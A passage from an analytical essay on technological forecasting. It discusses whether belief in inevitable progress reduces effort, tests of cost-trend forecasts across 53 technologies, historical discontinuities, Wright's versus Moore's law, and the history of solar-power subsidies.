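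### Thiel's definite and indefinite optimism

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, made a similar complaint about a whole country. *Peter Thiel’s CS183*, a set of notes on the course he taught at Stanford in 2012, divides attitudes to the future in two ways: optimistic or pessimistic, and definite or indefinite. A definite optimist has a particular better future in mind and works on it. An indefinite optimist expects things to improve without knowing how, and so keeps his options open. (The notes also use the word "determinate" for the definite view, but they mean that people can know and control the future, which is almost the opposite of technological determinism.)

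Thiel classed the United States as definite until the 1950s or 60s and as indefinite from about 1982. One of his examples of the older attitude is the Reber plan of the 1940s, an amateur theatre producer's proposal to dam San Francisco Bay and fill in about 20,000 acres of it. Congress held hearings on the plan, which Thiel thought people today would dismiss as lunacy. The plan was definite, but it would not have worked, because the new freshwater lakes would have evaporated too quickly.

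Kurzweil does not fit neatly into either camp. He makes definite forecasts, with dates and powers of ten, but assigns no work to anyone in particular. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Thiel which number would show someone waking from a long nap that technological stagnation had ended. Thiel rejected the question because the answer depended on what people did in the meantime, and napping would not help. He objected to Kurzweil's book for the same reason, saying it presented a future in which all anyone has to do is "sit back, eat popcorn" and watch.

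Thiel (2014), in *The Challenge of the Future*, cites Americans of the late 1960s, who looked forward to a four-day working week, almost free energy and holidays on the moon. He thinks their only mistake was to expect all this as "something automatic". The example shows that a confident forecast can fail, but not that the confidence caused the failure. Thiel told Cowen that the main cause was regulation, estimating that it cost about $100,000 to start a software company but about $1 billion to get a new drug approved.

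### The idle argument

The worry that a fixed future makes effort pointless is more than two thousand years old. Cicero (1914), in *de Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC in a modern translation, sets out what the Greeks called the idle argument, or lazy argument:

1. Either it is fated that you will recover from this illness, or it is fated that you will not.
2. If it is fated that you will recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor.
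3. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not do so whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything is fated, but he rejected the argument. The mistake is in the words "whether or not". It may be fated that you will recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too. Cicero gives the example of Laius, who was fated to father Oedipus but could not do so without sleeping with a woman. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, adds that "if I don't go to the hospital, I will die" can be true even of someone who is certain to go and certain to live.

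In another, much harsher Stoic image, a dog tied to a moving cart can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. O'Keefe argues that Chrysippus cannot have meant that outcomes happen regardless of what people do, because that would contradict the rest of his theory. Kurzweil's river is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that progress continues because enough people keep working around each obstacle, or that nothing anyone does makes any difference. His evidence about wars and depressions supports at most the first reading, since engineers kept working through all of them.

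Cicero also reports an objection from Carneades, a later philosopher of the rival Academy, that if prior causes fix everything, including the call to the doctor, then nothing is in our power. This is a serious problem for the Stoics, but forecasters need not answer it, because extending a trend does not require believing that everything is fated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Carneades also held that a true statement about the future does not cause what it describes. If someone correctly predicts that a patient will recover, the treatment is still what cures the patient.

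### Predictable because people will work at it

Chrysippus's reply also answers the puzzle Yudkowsky raised. Suppose a technology will arrive if people work on it and won't otherwise, and there is a 99 per cent chance that they will work on it. A forecaster can then correctly give it a 99 per cent chance of arriving, even though its arrival depends entirely on the work.

Marxists debated this objection long before it was raised about the Singularity. The Marxist writer John Molyneux asks why anyone should fight for socialism if Marx proved that it is inevitable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a remark quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), argued that the revolution was inevitable because of what rational people were bound to do, not in spite of it. The article answers the objection that people are not always rational by pointing out that buyers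 and sellers aren't either, yet economists still use supply and demand to predict their behavior.

One weakness of the comparison is that a buyer gets what she pays for, whereas a revolutionary takes the risk herself and the benefits go to everyone, including those who stayed at home. A rational worker may well wait for others to act, as More's Passive Singularitarian does. Chip engineers are more like the buyer, because their employers pay them whether or not they have heard of the Singularity. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that people will keep improving chips, but less safe to predict that enough of them will work on making the result good, because most of the benefit of that work goes to people who did not contribute to it.

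One person's effort can matter a great deal without visibly changing the trend. Suppose 100,000 equally productive engineers need twenty years to develop a technology that will prevent 10,000 deaths a day. If progress is proportional to the number of engineers, each one brings the date forward by a hundred-thousandth of twenty years, or about an hour and three quarters. No forecaster could detect that, but it saves about 700 lives. If an engineer's employer could replace her with someone 90 per cent as productive, the difference she makes falls to about 70 lives. The same calculation gives the harm each engineer does by working on a technology that kills people.

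### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

People react to the forecasts they hear, which the discussion so far has left out. A forecast is self-fulfilling if those reactions make it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A warning of heavy traffic on one road can leave that road clear, because drivers avoid it.

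Thiel told Cowen that success in software attracted more people into the field, which produced more success, while failure in nuclear engineering led sensible parents to steer their children elsewhere. But any general career advice is wrong if everybody follows it, because they all end up competing for the same jobs.

A forecast that superintelligence is inevitable could have either effect, depending on who believes it.

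| Who believes the forecast | What they may do | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and states | Race to get there first | Self-fulfilling |
| People who would like to stop it | Give up | Self-fulfilling |
| Enthusiasts | Leave the work to others | Self-defeating |
| People who are alarmed by it | Organise against it | Self-defeating |

More was worried that confident forecasts would discourage enthusiasts. Fisher and Severini were thinking of companies and states when they argued that belief in AGI could make it inevitable. The effect on companies and states is probably much stronger, because they have far more money than a few enthusiasts.

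Passivity can more easily undermine forecasts of a *good* result. If people who might have worked on safety relax because they expect everything to turn out well, the technology can arrive on time without bringing the predicted benefits. Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest against these forecasts, whether or not Kurzweil's dates are right.

### Evidence that belief in inevitability reduces effort

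There is very little direct evidence for this objection. More's evidence was his impression of some people he had come across, and he could not know whether they would have exercised if they had expected less of medicine. Thiel pointed to American saving and investment. According to the notes on his course, households saved about 4 per cent, and government borrowing pushed the national figure down to about minus 6 per cent, while companies piled up cash they did not know how to invest. He asked how Americans could be so optimistic about a future that nobody was working towards. But saving and investment also depend on interest rates, taxes and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, and Thiel did not try to separate the effects of these from the effects of people's beliefs about the future.

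In a related 2008 study, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who had read a passage denying free will cheated more on a test, but later and larger studies mostly failed to reproduce this. The study also measured cheating rather than effort, and a student can doubt free will without thinking that any particular technology is inevitable.

Chrysippus showed that fate gives nobody a good reason to stop trying, but people who believe in fate may stop anyway. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who attacked the Stoics around AD 200, seems to have recognized this. According to *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022), one of his arguments succeeds, namely that *believing* in determinism is too risky, whether or not determinism is true.

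Many people have also worked harder for a goal they believed was inevitable. Molyneux notes that Marx combined activism with his science of history throughout his life. The founders of Mechanize, who think that the full automation of work is certain, started a company to bring it about. These are anecdotes too, and they involve unusually committed people, but they show that belief in inevitability does not always make people passive. The difference may be whether believers see a job for themselves. Marx and the Mechanize founders did, whereas More's longevity advocates were waiting for others to find a cure.

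## Forecasts of cost tested on 53 technologies

Kurzweil accepted that anyone who extends a curve has to check that its causes will continue. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this condition made it impossible to predict history. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict the future, and two of its arguments apply directly to technology.

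One is that trends are not laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" only because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same movements, which is not true of a society. A trend describes what happened over some period, and it may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people confuse with a law. He also pointed out that history happens only once. In a passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, he says that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not help us predict that it will become a butterfly.

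The other argument is that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people discover, and nobody can know today what they will only find out tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Someone who understood in 1957 how it would work would, in effect, already have invented it.

Both arguments seem to count against forecasting what a technology will cost, because costs fall largely when people discover cheaper ways of making things, and nobody can list those discoveries in advance. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well such forecasts work in practice. It used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at some past date and comparing them with what happened.

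### A steady drift with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law in its general form, in which a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. They work with y, the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year's value is the previous year's plus two terms:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. If μ is −0.1, the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. The shock, n(t), is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. If K is 0.1, then in roughly two years out of three the cost is within about 10 per cent of where the drift alone would have taken it.

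The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price by 10 per cent this year, the model applies next year's expected fall to the higher price. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the whole record assumes instead that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that their version gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the last m years. This can go wrong in two ways. There will be τ further shocks, each with a variance of K², which together contribute K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m. Adding the two parts gives:

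error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a technology with K = 0.1 and m = 20. One standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the last column converts it from logarithms into a multiple of the cost.

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the estimated drift (τ²/m) | One standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
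| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.63 | 1.9 |

So about two-thirds of the time, the actual cost in 20 years should be within a factor of 1.9 of the forecast. At 20 years the two sources of error are equal, because the forecast covers as many years as the data. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend is the larger source.

If this technology's drift is −0.1, its cost should fall more than sevenfold in 20 years, so a 1.9-fold error leaves little doubt that it will be much cheaper. The date when it will reach a given price is less certain. The error in that date is the standard deviation divided by the yearly drift, or about two and a half years for a forecast five years ahead and more than six for one 20 years ahead.

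The formula treats K as known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same few years of data, which makes large misses more common than a bell curve predicts. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails.

### What 6,391 hindcasts found

Most cost records are short, often only 15 or 20 years, so data from a single technology cannot test a forecasting method well. Farmer and Lafond therefore had to combine technologies that behave very differently, as these examples from their data show.

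| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this, but suggested that investors in technology may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

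They made the errors comparable by dividing each by the technology's estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the scaled errors from forecasting the cost of DNA sequencing one year ahead and milk 20 years ahead come from the same distribution. This requires the bold assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in μ and K. But it also provides a reply to Popper's caterpillar argument, since someone who has watched dozens of caterpillars can say how often they change into something else, even without knowing why.

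Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each of these, they started at every possible date and used the previous six years of data (so m = 5) to forecast the cost in every later year of the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are not independent, since a good year tends to follow another good year. They added a parameter, θ, for the part of last year's shock that carries over into this year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at almost every horizon. In the example with K = 0.1 and m = 20, the change raises the factor from 1.3 to 1.4 at five years and from 1.9 to 2.4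 at 20 years.

There is some reason to doubt this correction. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, but estimates from the individual records average only about 0.25, a value that their tests reject. The short records may give poor estimates, or θ may be making up for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The sizes of the errors are measurements, so they do not depend on the explanation.

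Popper claimed that trends last only while their conditions do. When Farmer and Lafond increased m from 4 to 16, the errors shrank roughly as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If conditions had kept changing, the older data would have been useless or misleading, so conditions must have stayed fairly stable for most of these technologies.

Some trends broke, and Farmer and Lafond did not try to detect or model these breaks. They left the affected records in the test, so the measured errors include the resulting misses. For example, solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which gives solar a larger K and so a wider range of forecasts. This approach works as long as future breaks are about as common and severe as past ones.

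### Limits of the sample

The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because forecasts for the same technology from 1990 and 1991, for example, share most of their data and most of the shocks that follow. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this overlap by simulating thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape to see how much the results would vary by chance. By their counting rule, American milk supplies about a fifth of the forecasts, but giving every technology equal weight does not change the overall pattern.

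Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead, and only the record for milk is long enough to test one more than 34 years ahead. More than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted. This would happen if the decline in costs levelled off, but with so few long records it could also be chance.

The technologies are not a representative sample of inventions either. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records they could find, which leaves out technologies that never reached the market, since nobody compiles such records for them. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the data for many of these stop around 1970 because they come from a book published in 1972.

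Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies in a way that makes the forecasts look better than they were. They kept a technology only if it improved over its whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have been excluded, along with the forecasts that failed worst. They repeated the test on randomly chosen halves of the 53 and got similar results, but neither half included the technologies they had already removed, so the test cannot show the effect of removing them.

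### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Nuclear power was one of the 13 technologies Farmer and Lafond removed. They compare its cost with those of coal and solar modules to show how widely trends can differ within one industry.

Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and in 2013 it was about the same as in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States has generally become two or three times more expensive since the early plants. The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation.

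These figures are not directly comparable, because the coal figure covers only the fuel, the solar figure covers only the modules, and the nuclear figure covers the electricity a plant produces. Part of the rise in nuclear costs also reflects a change in the product, because it paid for greater safety.

Nuclear and solar power began at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells first proved useful on a satellite launched in 1958. Extending trends could not have predicted how their costs would differ, because neither technology had a cost trend yet. Even later, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

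Past costs alone do not show why costs fell, or whether governments could have made solar power cheaper sooner by subsidising it. Forecasts from Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, are about as accurate as those based on time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that this is because production has usually grown exponentially while costs fell exponentially.

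### The solar forecast and later prices

Farmer and Lafond used their model to forecast the price of solar modules up to 2030, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15, m = 33 and θ = 0.63. Their formula gives the following values, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Middle forecast | Two-thirds range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.06–1.28 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.42 | 0.02–1.18 |

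They put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent.

At the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard solar modules for about $0.10 per watt, or $0.07 in 2013 dollars. This was about a quarter of the middle forecast for 2024 and half of the one for 2030, though still inside the 95 per cent range. American buyers, who faced high tariffs, paid about $0.25, or $0.19 in 2013 dollars, which is within the two-thirds range. The paper's data are average selling prices worldwide, so the right price to compare with its forecasts is somewhere between these two. The Chinese price also reflects a glut in which many manufacturers were losing money.

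Prices fell, as the forecast predicted, and stayed within its margins, but they fell faster than its middle estimate. Sceptics who doubted that the trend could continue were wrong, at least up to 2024. A single technology cannot show that the margins are the right width, so the pooled hindcasts are a better test of them.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar production, with much less success. At the past rate of growth, solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. They had warned that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does, and they gave no margins of error for this extrapolation. Even a good forecast of a technology's cost is of little use for predicting how fast people will install it.

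### Sudden jumps in past trends

Cost is also one of the easier things to forecast. Many claims about future technology, including claims about the length of tasks that AI can complete, are about what machines will be able to do at all. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in such abilities.

They measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. They counted a jump at least 10 years early as a discontinuity and one at least 100 years early as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

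| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps. The jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, almost a third, but that share overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts, 2019), so they were mostly looking where they expected to find jumps.

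The ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had different causes. Some came from new knowledge, as Popper's argument would suggest. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Physicists had discovered fission less than seven years earlier, so nobody could have predicted this jump from the record of chemical explosives. Similarly, physicists had understood a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin (−243°C), but in 1987 researchers found one that did so above 90 kelvin.

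Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold, and a careful observer might have predicted them. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so anyone following the progress of rockets could have worked out that a huge jump in speed was coming.

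In a few cases the main cause was that one person wanted to build something. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and kept raising money after the early failures. News had previously crossed by ship, so the first cable would have been a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate whenever it came, and one person could do little to change the size of that jump. But Grace suggests that Field's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

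Discontinuities were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures closer to what people wanted the product for. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For example, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because cost can follow a steady trend even when what people can do changes suddenly.

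Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If further checking confirms it, forecasters should put less weight on the old trend after a large jump.

### What Popper's arguments still rule out

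Forecasting a cost does not require knowing a discovery before anyone makes it, which Popper rightly said is impossible. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules without knowing how engineers would make them cheaper. Popper limited his argument to events that depend on the growth of knowledge. Costs depend on that growth, yet people can forecast them up to 20 years ahead with known margins of error.

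His distinction between trends and laws still holds in a weaker form. The hindcasts show that a cost trend is good evidence about the next decade or two, but they do not make it a law. The margins of error are based on how often trends have broken in the past. They will be too narrow if breaks become more common, which past data cannot rule out.

Popper's argument about knowledge still applies fully where there is no past record to extend. In 1937, nobody could have used past trends to predict the date of the first nuclear weapon. Some of Kurzweil's forecasts extend a record and others don't. Computing power per dollar is a cost trend with a century of data, so extending it for ten or twenty years is reasonable. But no machine has yet matched people at everything, so there is no trend from which to predict when one will. To forecast such a machine from the falling cost of computing, Kurzweil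 has to assume that people will discover how to build it by the time they can afford the hardware.

The cost forecasts are also conditional, as Popper said predictions should be. The records come from decades in which companies kept investing in these technologies and customers kept buying them. They show what to expect if that continues, but not what would happen if people stopped or tried much harder.

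## Whether time or effort makes a technology cheaper

The forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested use only past costs and their dates. In 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule based on production instead. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. The general form of Moore's law does not include production.

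Suppose a government buys a million solar panels that nobody would otherwise have ordered. The purchase makes every later panel cheaper if Wright's law is right, but has no effect on what later panels cost if Moore's law is right. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) calls progress under Moore's law "inexorable" because it depends on time and not on anything people control, such as research.

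### Why cost records rarely separate the two laws

Let Z be cumulative production, counted as a multiple of its starting value, and let c be the cost of one unit. Wright's law says:

c = c₀Z^(−b)

Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, this factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, the figure Wright found for aeroplanes.

Now suppose production grows exponentially at a rate g. The running total soon grows at the same rate, so Z = e^(gt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives:

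c = c₀e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law, with the cost falling at a rate of bg a year, where g is the growth rate of production. With b = 0.32 and g = 0.30, the rate is 0.096, and after ten years the cost is 38 per cent of its starting value. If production grows at only 0.10, the cost is still 73 per cent of its starting value. A forecaster who fitted Moore's law during the years of fast growth would predict 38 per cent in both cases, while one who accounted for production growth would predict 73 per cent in the second. As long as growth stays at 0.30, both forecasters are right, and the cost record can't be used to tell which of them understands the cause.

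Even erratic production does little to help separate the effect of effort from that of time, because cumulative production smooths out the swings and can still grow almost exponentially. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of cumulative production's yearly growth is only about tanh(g/2) times that of production's yearly growth, where g is production's average growth rate. At g = 0.10, the standard deviation of growth is therefore less than a quarter as large for cumulative production as for production.

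Nagy and colleagues used historical data on 62 technologies to test how well several formulas forecast costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual output alone did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience lowers costs beyond the effect of economies of scale. A formula combining time and experience fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

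Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies. When the cost forecast from one law was too high, the forecast from the other usually was too, by about as much. Wright's law did slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. But its forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. For solar modules, multiplying the growth rate of cumulative production by b gives a yearly fall of 0.1209, compared with 0.1213 when the fall is measured directly.

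Their estimates also give a reason not to read b as the effect of experience. For American milk, b is about 2.6, which would mean that doubling all the milk ever produced cuts the cost by 83 per cent. The figure is this high because dairy farming improved steadily while its output grew by less than 1 per cent a year, and Wright's law attributes all of the improvement to that growth.

### Cheaper products also sell more

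Lower prices can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. The economist William Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of how much learning reduces costs will therefore generally be too high.

The error can be large. Suppose experience has no effect, and a product's cost falls by 4 per cent a year because of discoveries made elsewhere. Each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 1 per cent, and rising incomes add another 8.5 per cent a year, so production grows by 12.5 per cent a year. Someone who fits Wright's law to these figures will find b = 4/12.5 = 0.32, the classic 20 per cent saving per doubling. A government that subsidised production because of this estimate would not make costs fall any faster.

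*The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, makes the related criticism that the standard curve attributes every fall in cost to deployment, although several other mechanisms, including research, can reduce costs. Some technologies improve a great deal before anyone has sold a unit, and cumulative production cannot explain that improvement.

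### American war production

To separate the two laws, researchers need a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not simply grow exponentially. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board issued new criteria for awarding contracts that put speed of delivery first and did not include price. Orders later levelled off and fell as the needs of the war changed.

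Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against the idea that only a high rate of output kept the cars cheap. It does not show whether experience or time was responsible, because both were still increasing.

Lafond and colleagues compared many products. In their main model, the monthly change in the logarithm of a product's cost equals a constant plus a multiple of the change in the logarithm of its cumulative production. The constant measures the fall in cost that comes with time, and the multiple measures the effect of experience. Two factories that operate through the same months get the same benefit from time, so if one gains experience much faster, the difference in their costs helps to show how much experience lowers costs.

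They applied this to three sets of data.

| Data | Measure of cost | Saving per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| 7 branches of military supply | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Experience accounts for the rest of the fall in each row. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, keeps that conclusion.

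The firmest result comes from the labour records. With contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out the original estimate. The researchers also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Other plausible guesses mostly raise the share due to time, to at most about 70 per cent. The effect of experience also varied widely around the average, and for some products there was almost none.

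The study separates work on a particular product from "time", which covers everything that made all the products cheaper at once. That may include better machine tools, ideas borrowed from other industries and government research. Much of this was itself part of the war effort, so the share due to time is probably larger than the share nobody could have changed.

If we apply an equal split to the earlier example, the effect of intervention is between its effects under the two laws. The table shows the cost after ten years as a percentage of the starting cost. All three versions are set to give the same cost when production grows at 0.30.

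| Growth rate of production | Wright's law | Half experience, half time | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 73% | 53% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 28% | 38% |

If time and effort contribute equally to falling costs, a technology that almost everyone neglects still gets cheaper, but after ten years it costs nearly twice as much as one that receives a lot of effort.

### Who paid for solar power

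Solar cell manufacturers needed customers who would pay far more for electricity than it cost from a power station. Satellite builders came first, because they had few alternatives. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government paid for research and bought panels in bulk to help manufacturers cut costs, until the Reagan administration reduced the budget. Japanese companies put small cells in pocket calculators, and from 1994 Japan's government subsidised rooftop panels.

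Germany then created a much larger market. A 2000 law guaranteed anyone who installed panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. The rate for new installations fell each year, so manufacturers had to keep cutting costs to retain customers. Electricity users paid for the scheme through a surcharge on their bills, and by the mid-2010s owners of solar installations were receiving roughly €10 billion a year. In 2009 and 2010 Germany installed nearly half of the world's new solar capacity.

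Chinese companies supplied much of this market. Some of their founders had trained in Australia, and the companies used Western investors' money to buy production equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. Chinese city governments subsidised the factories, and between 2004 and 2013 Chinese production grew by 76 per cent a year. The central government arranged large lines of credit after 2009 and introduced its own guaranteed prices in 2011, when Germany was cutting back.

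In VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues credit these Chinese cities' policies with about half of the fall in world solar prices since 2004. Subsidised companies got better at making panels, and what they learned spread to companies in other cities. Prices fell by 91 per cent between 2004 and 2019. Without half of that fall in dollars, panels in 2019 would have cost about six times as much as they did, or about three times as much if "half" is measured on a logarithmic scale.

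*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) credits China with about half of the recent fall in the cost of solar electricity, but only 0.05 per cent of the total decline. The disagreement about China's contribution is therefore almost entirely about how to count. Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, and about ten times cheaper after that. If it started at $10,000, it fell to $10 and then to $1. The last step saved $9 of the $9,999, and half of that $9 is about 0.05 per cent of the total.

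This way of counting is misleading because it makes any late improvement look trivial. In proportional terms, the tenfold fall was a quarter of the total decline, and China's half of it was about an eighth. The tenfold fall also made solar power cheap enough to compete with coal and gas. However, Baumgärtner and Farmer are right that most of the decline came before Chinese factories mattered.

Western governments mostly subsidized buyers of solar panels rather than manufacturers. pv magazine (2026) reports that OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, gave solar manufacturers only $3.9 billion over 15 years, more than half of it in the last two. In China, the most common forms of support were cheap loans and direct grants.

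Some of the recent fall in solar module prices comes from oversupply rather than learning. According to the research institute DIW Berlin, world demand in 2024 was half of what factories could produce. In 2025 modules sold for between €0.06 and €0.12 per watt, while a Chinese manufacturer's costs were about €0.18. Because manufacturers were selling at a loss, fitting Wright's law to these prices overstates how much experience has lowered costs.

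Installation also depends on policy. Columbia Business School notes that in June 2025, the month after China ended its guaranteed prices, the country installed 85 per cent less solar capacity than in May. Developers had rushed to finish before the prices ended, so the drop exaggerates the lasting effect, but it shows how much a deadline can change when people build.

### How official forecasts missed

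In the International Energy Agency's central scenario from 2010, the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. It reached that capacity around the beginning of 2015. Baumgärtner and Farmer add that the large computer models used to plan climate policy had long overestimated the future cost of renewable energy, while simple extensions of past trends did quite well.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also checked about 570 newer scenarios from 13 such models, and 85 per cent still put the cost of solar power above the middle of the two researchers' own forecast. A few scenarios even had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Most of the gap in costs disappeared when the researchers corrected the starting figures, so it came mainly from old data and not from a different view of how costs fall.

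If Wright's law is even partly right, such forecasts can be self-fulfilling. A planner who expects little deployment will predict high costs, and that prediction may keep governments out of the market.

The two laws' forecasts for solar power should soon diverge, because its growth has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at recent growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible rates of growth. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so the actual cost may still not show whether time or effort makes solar power cheaper.

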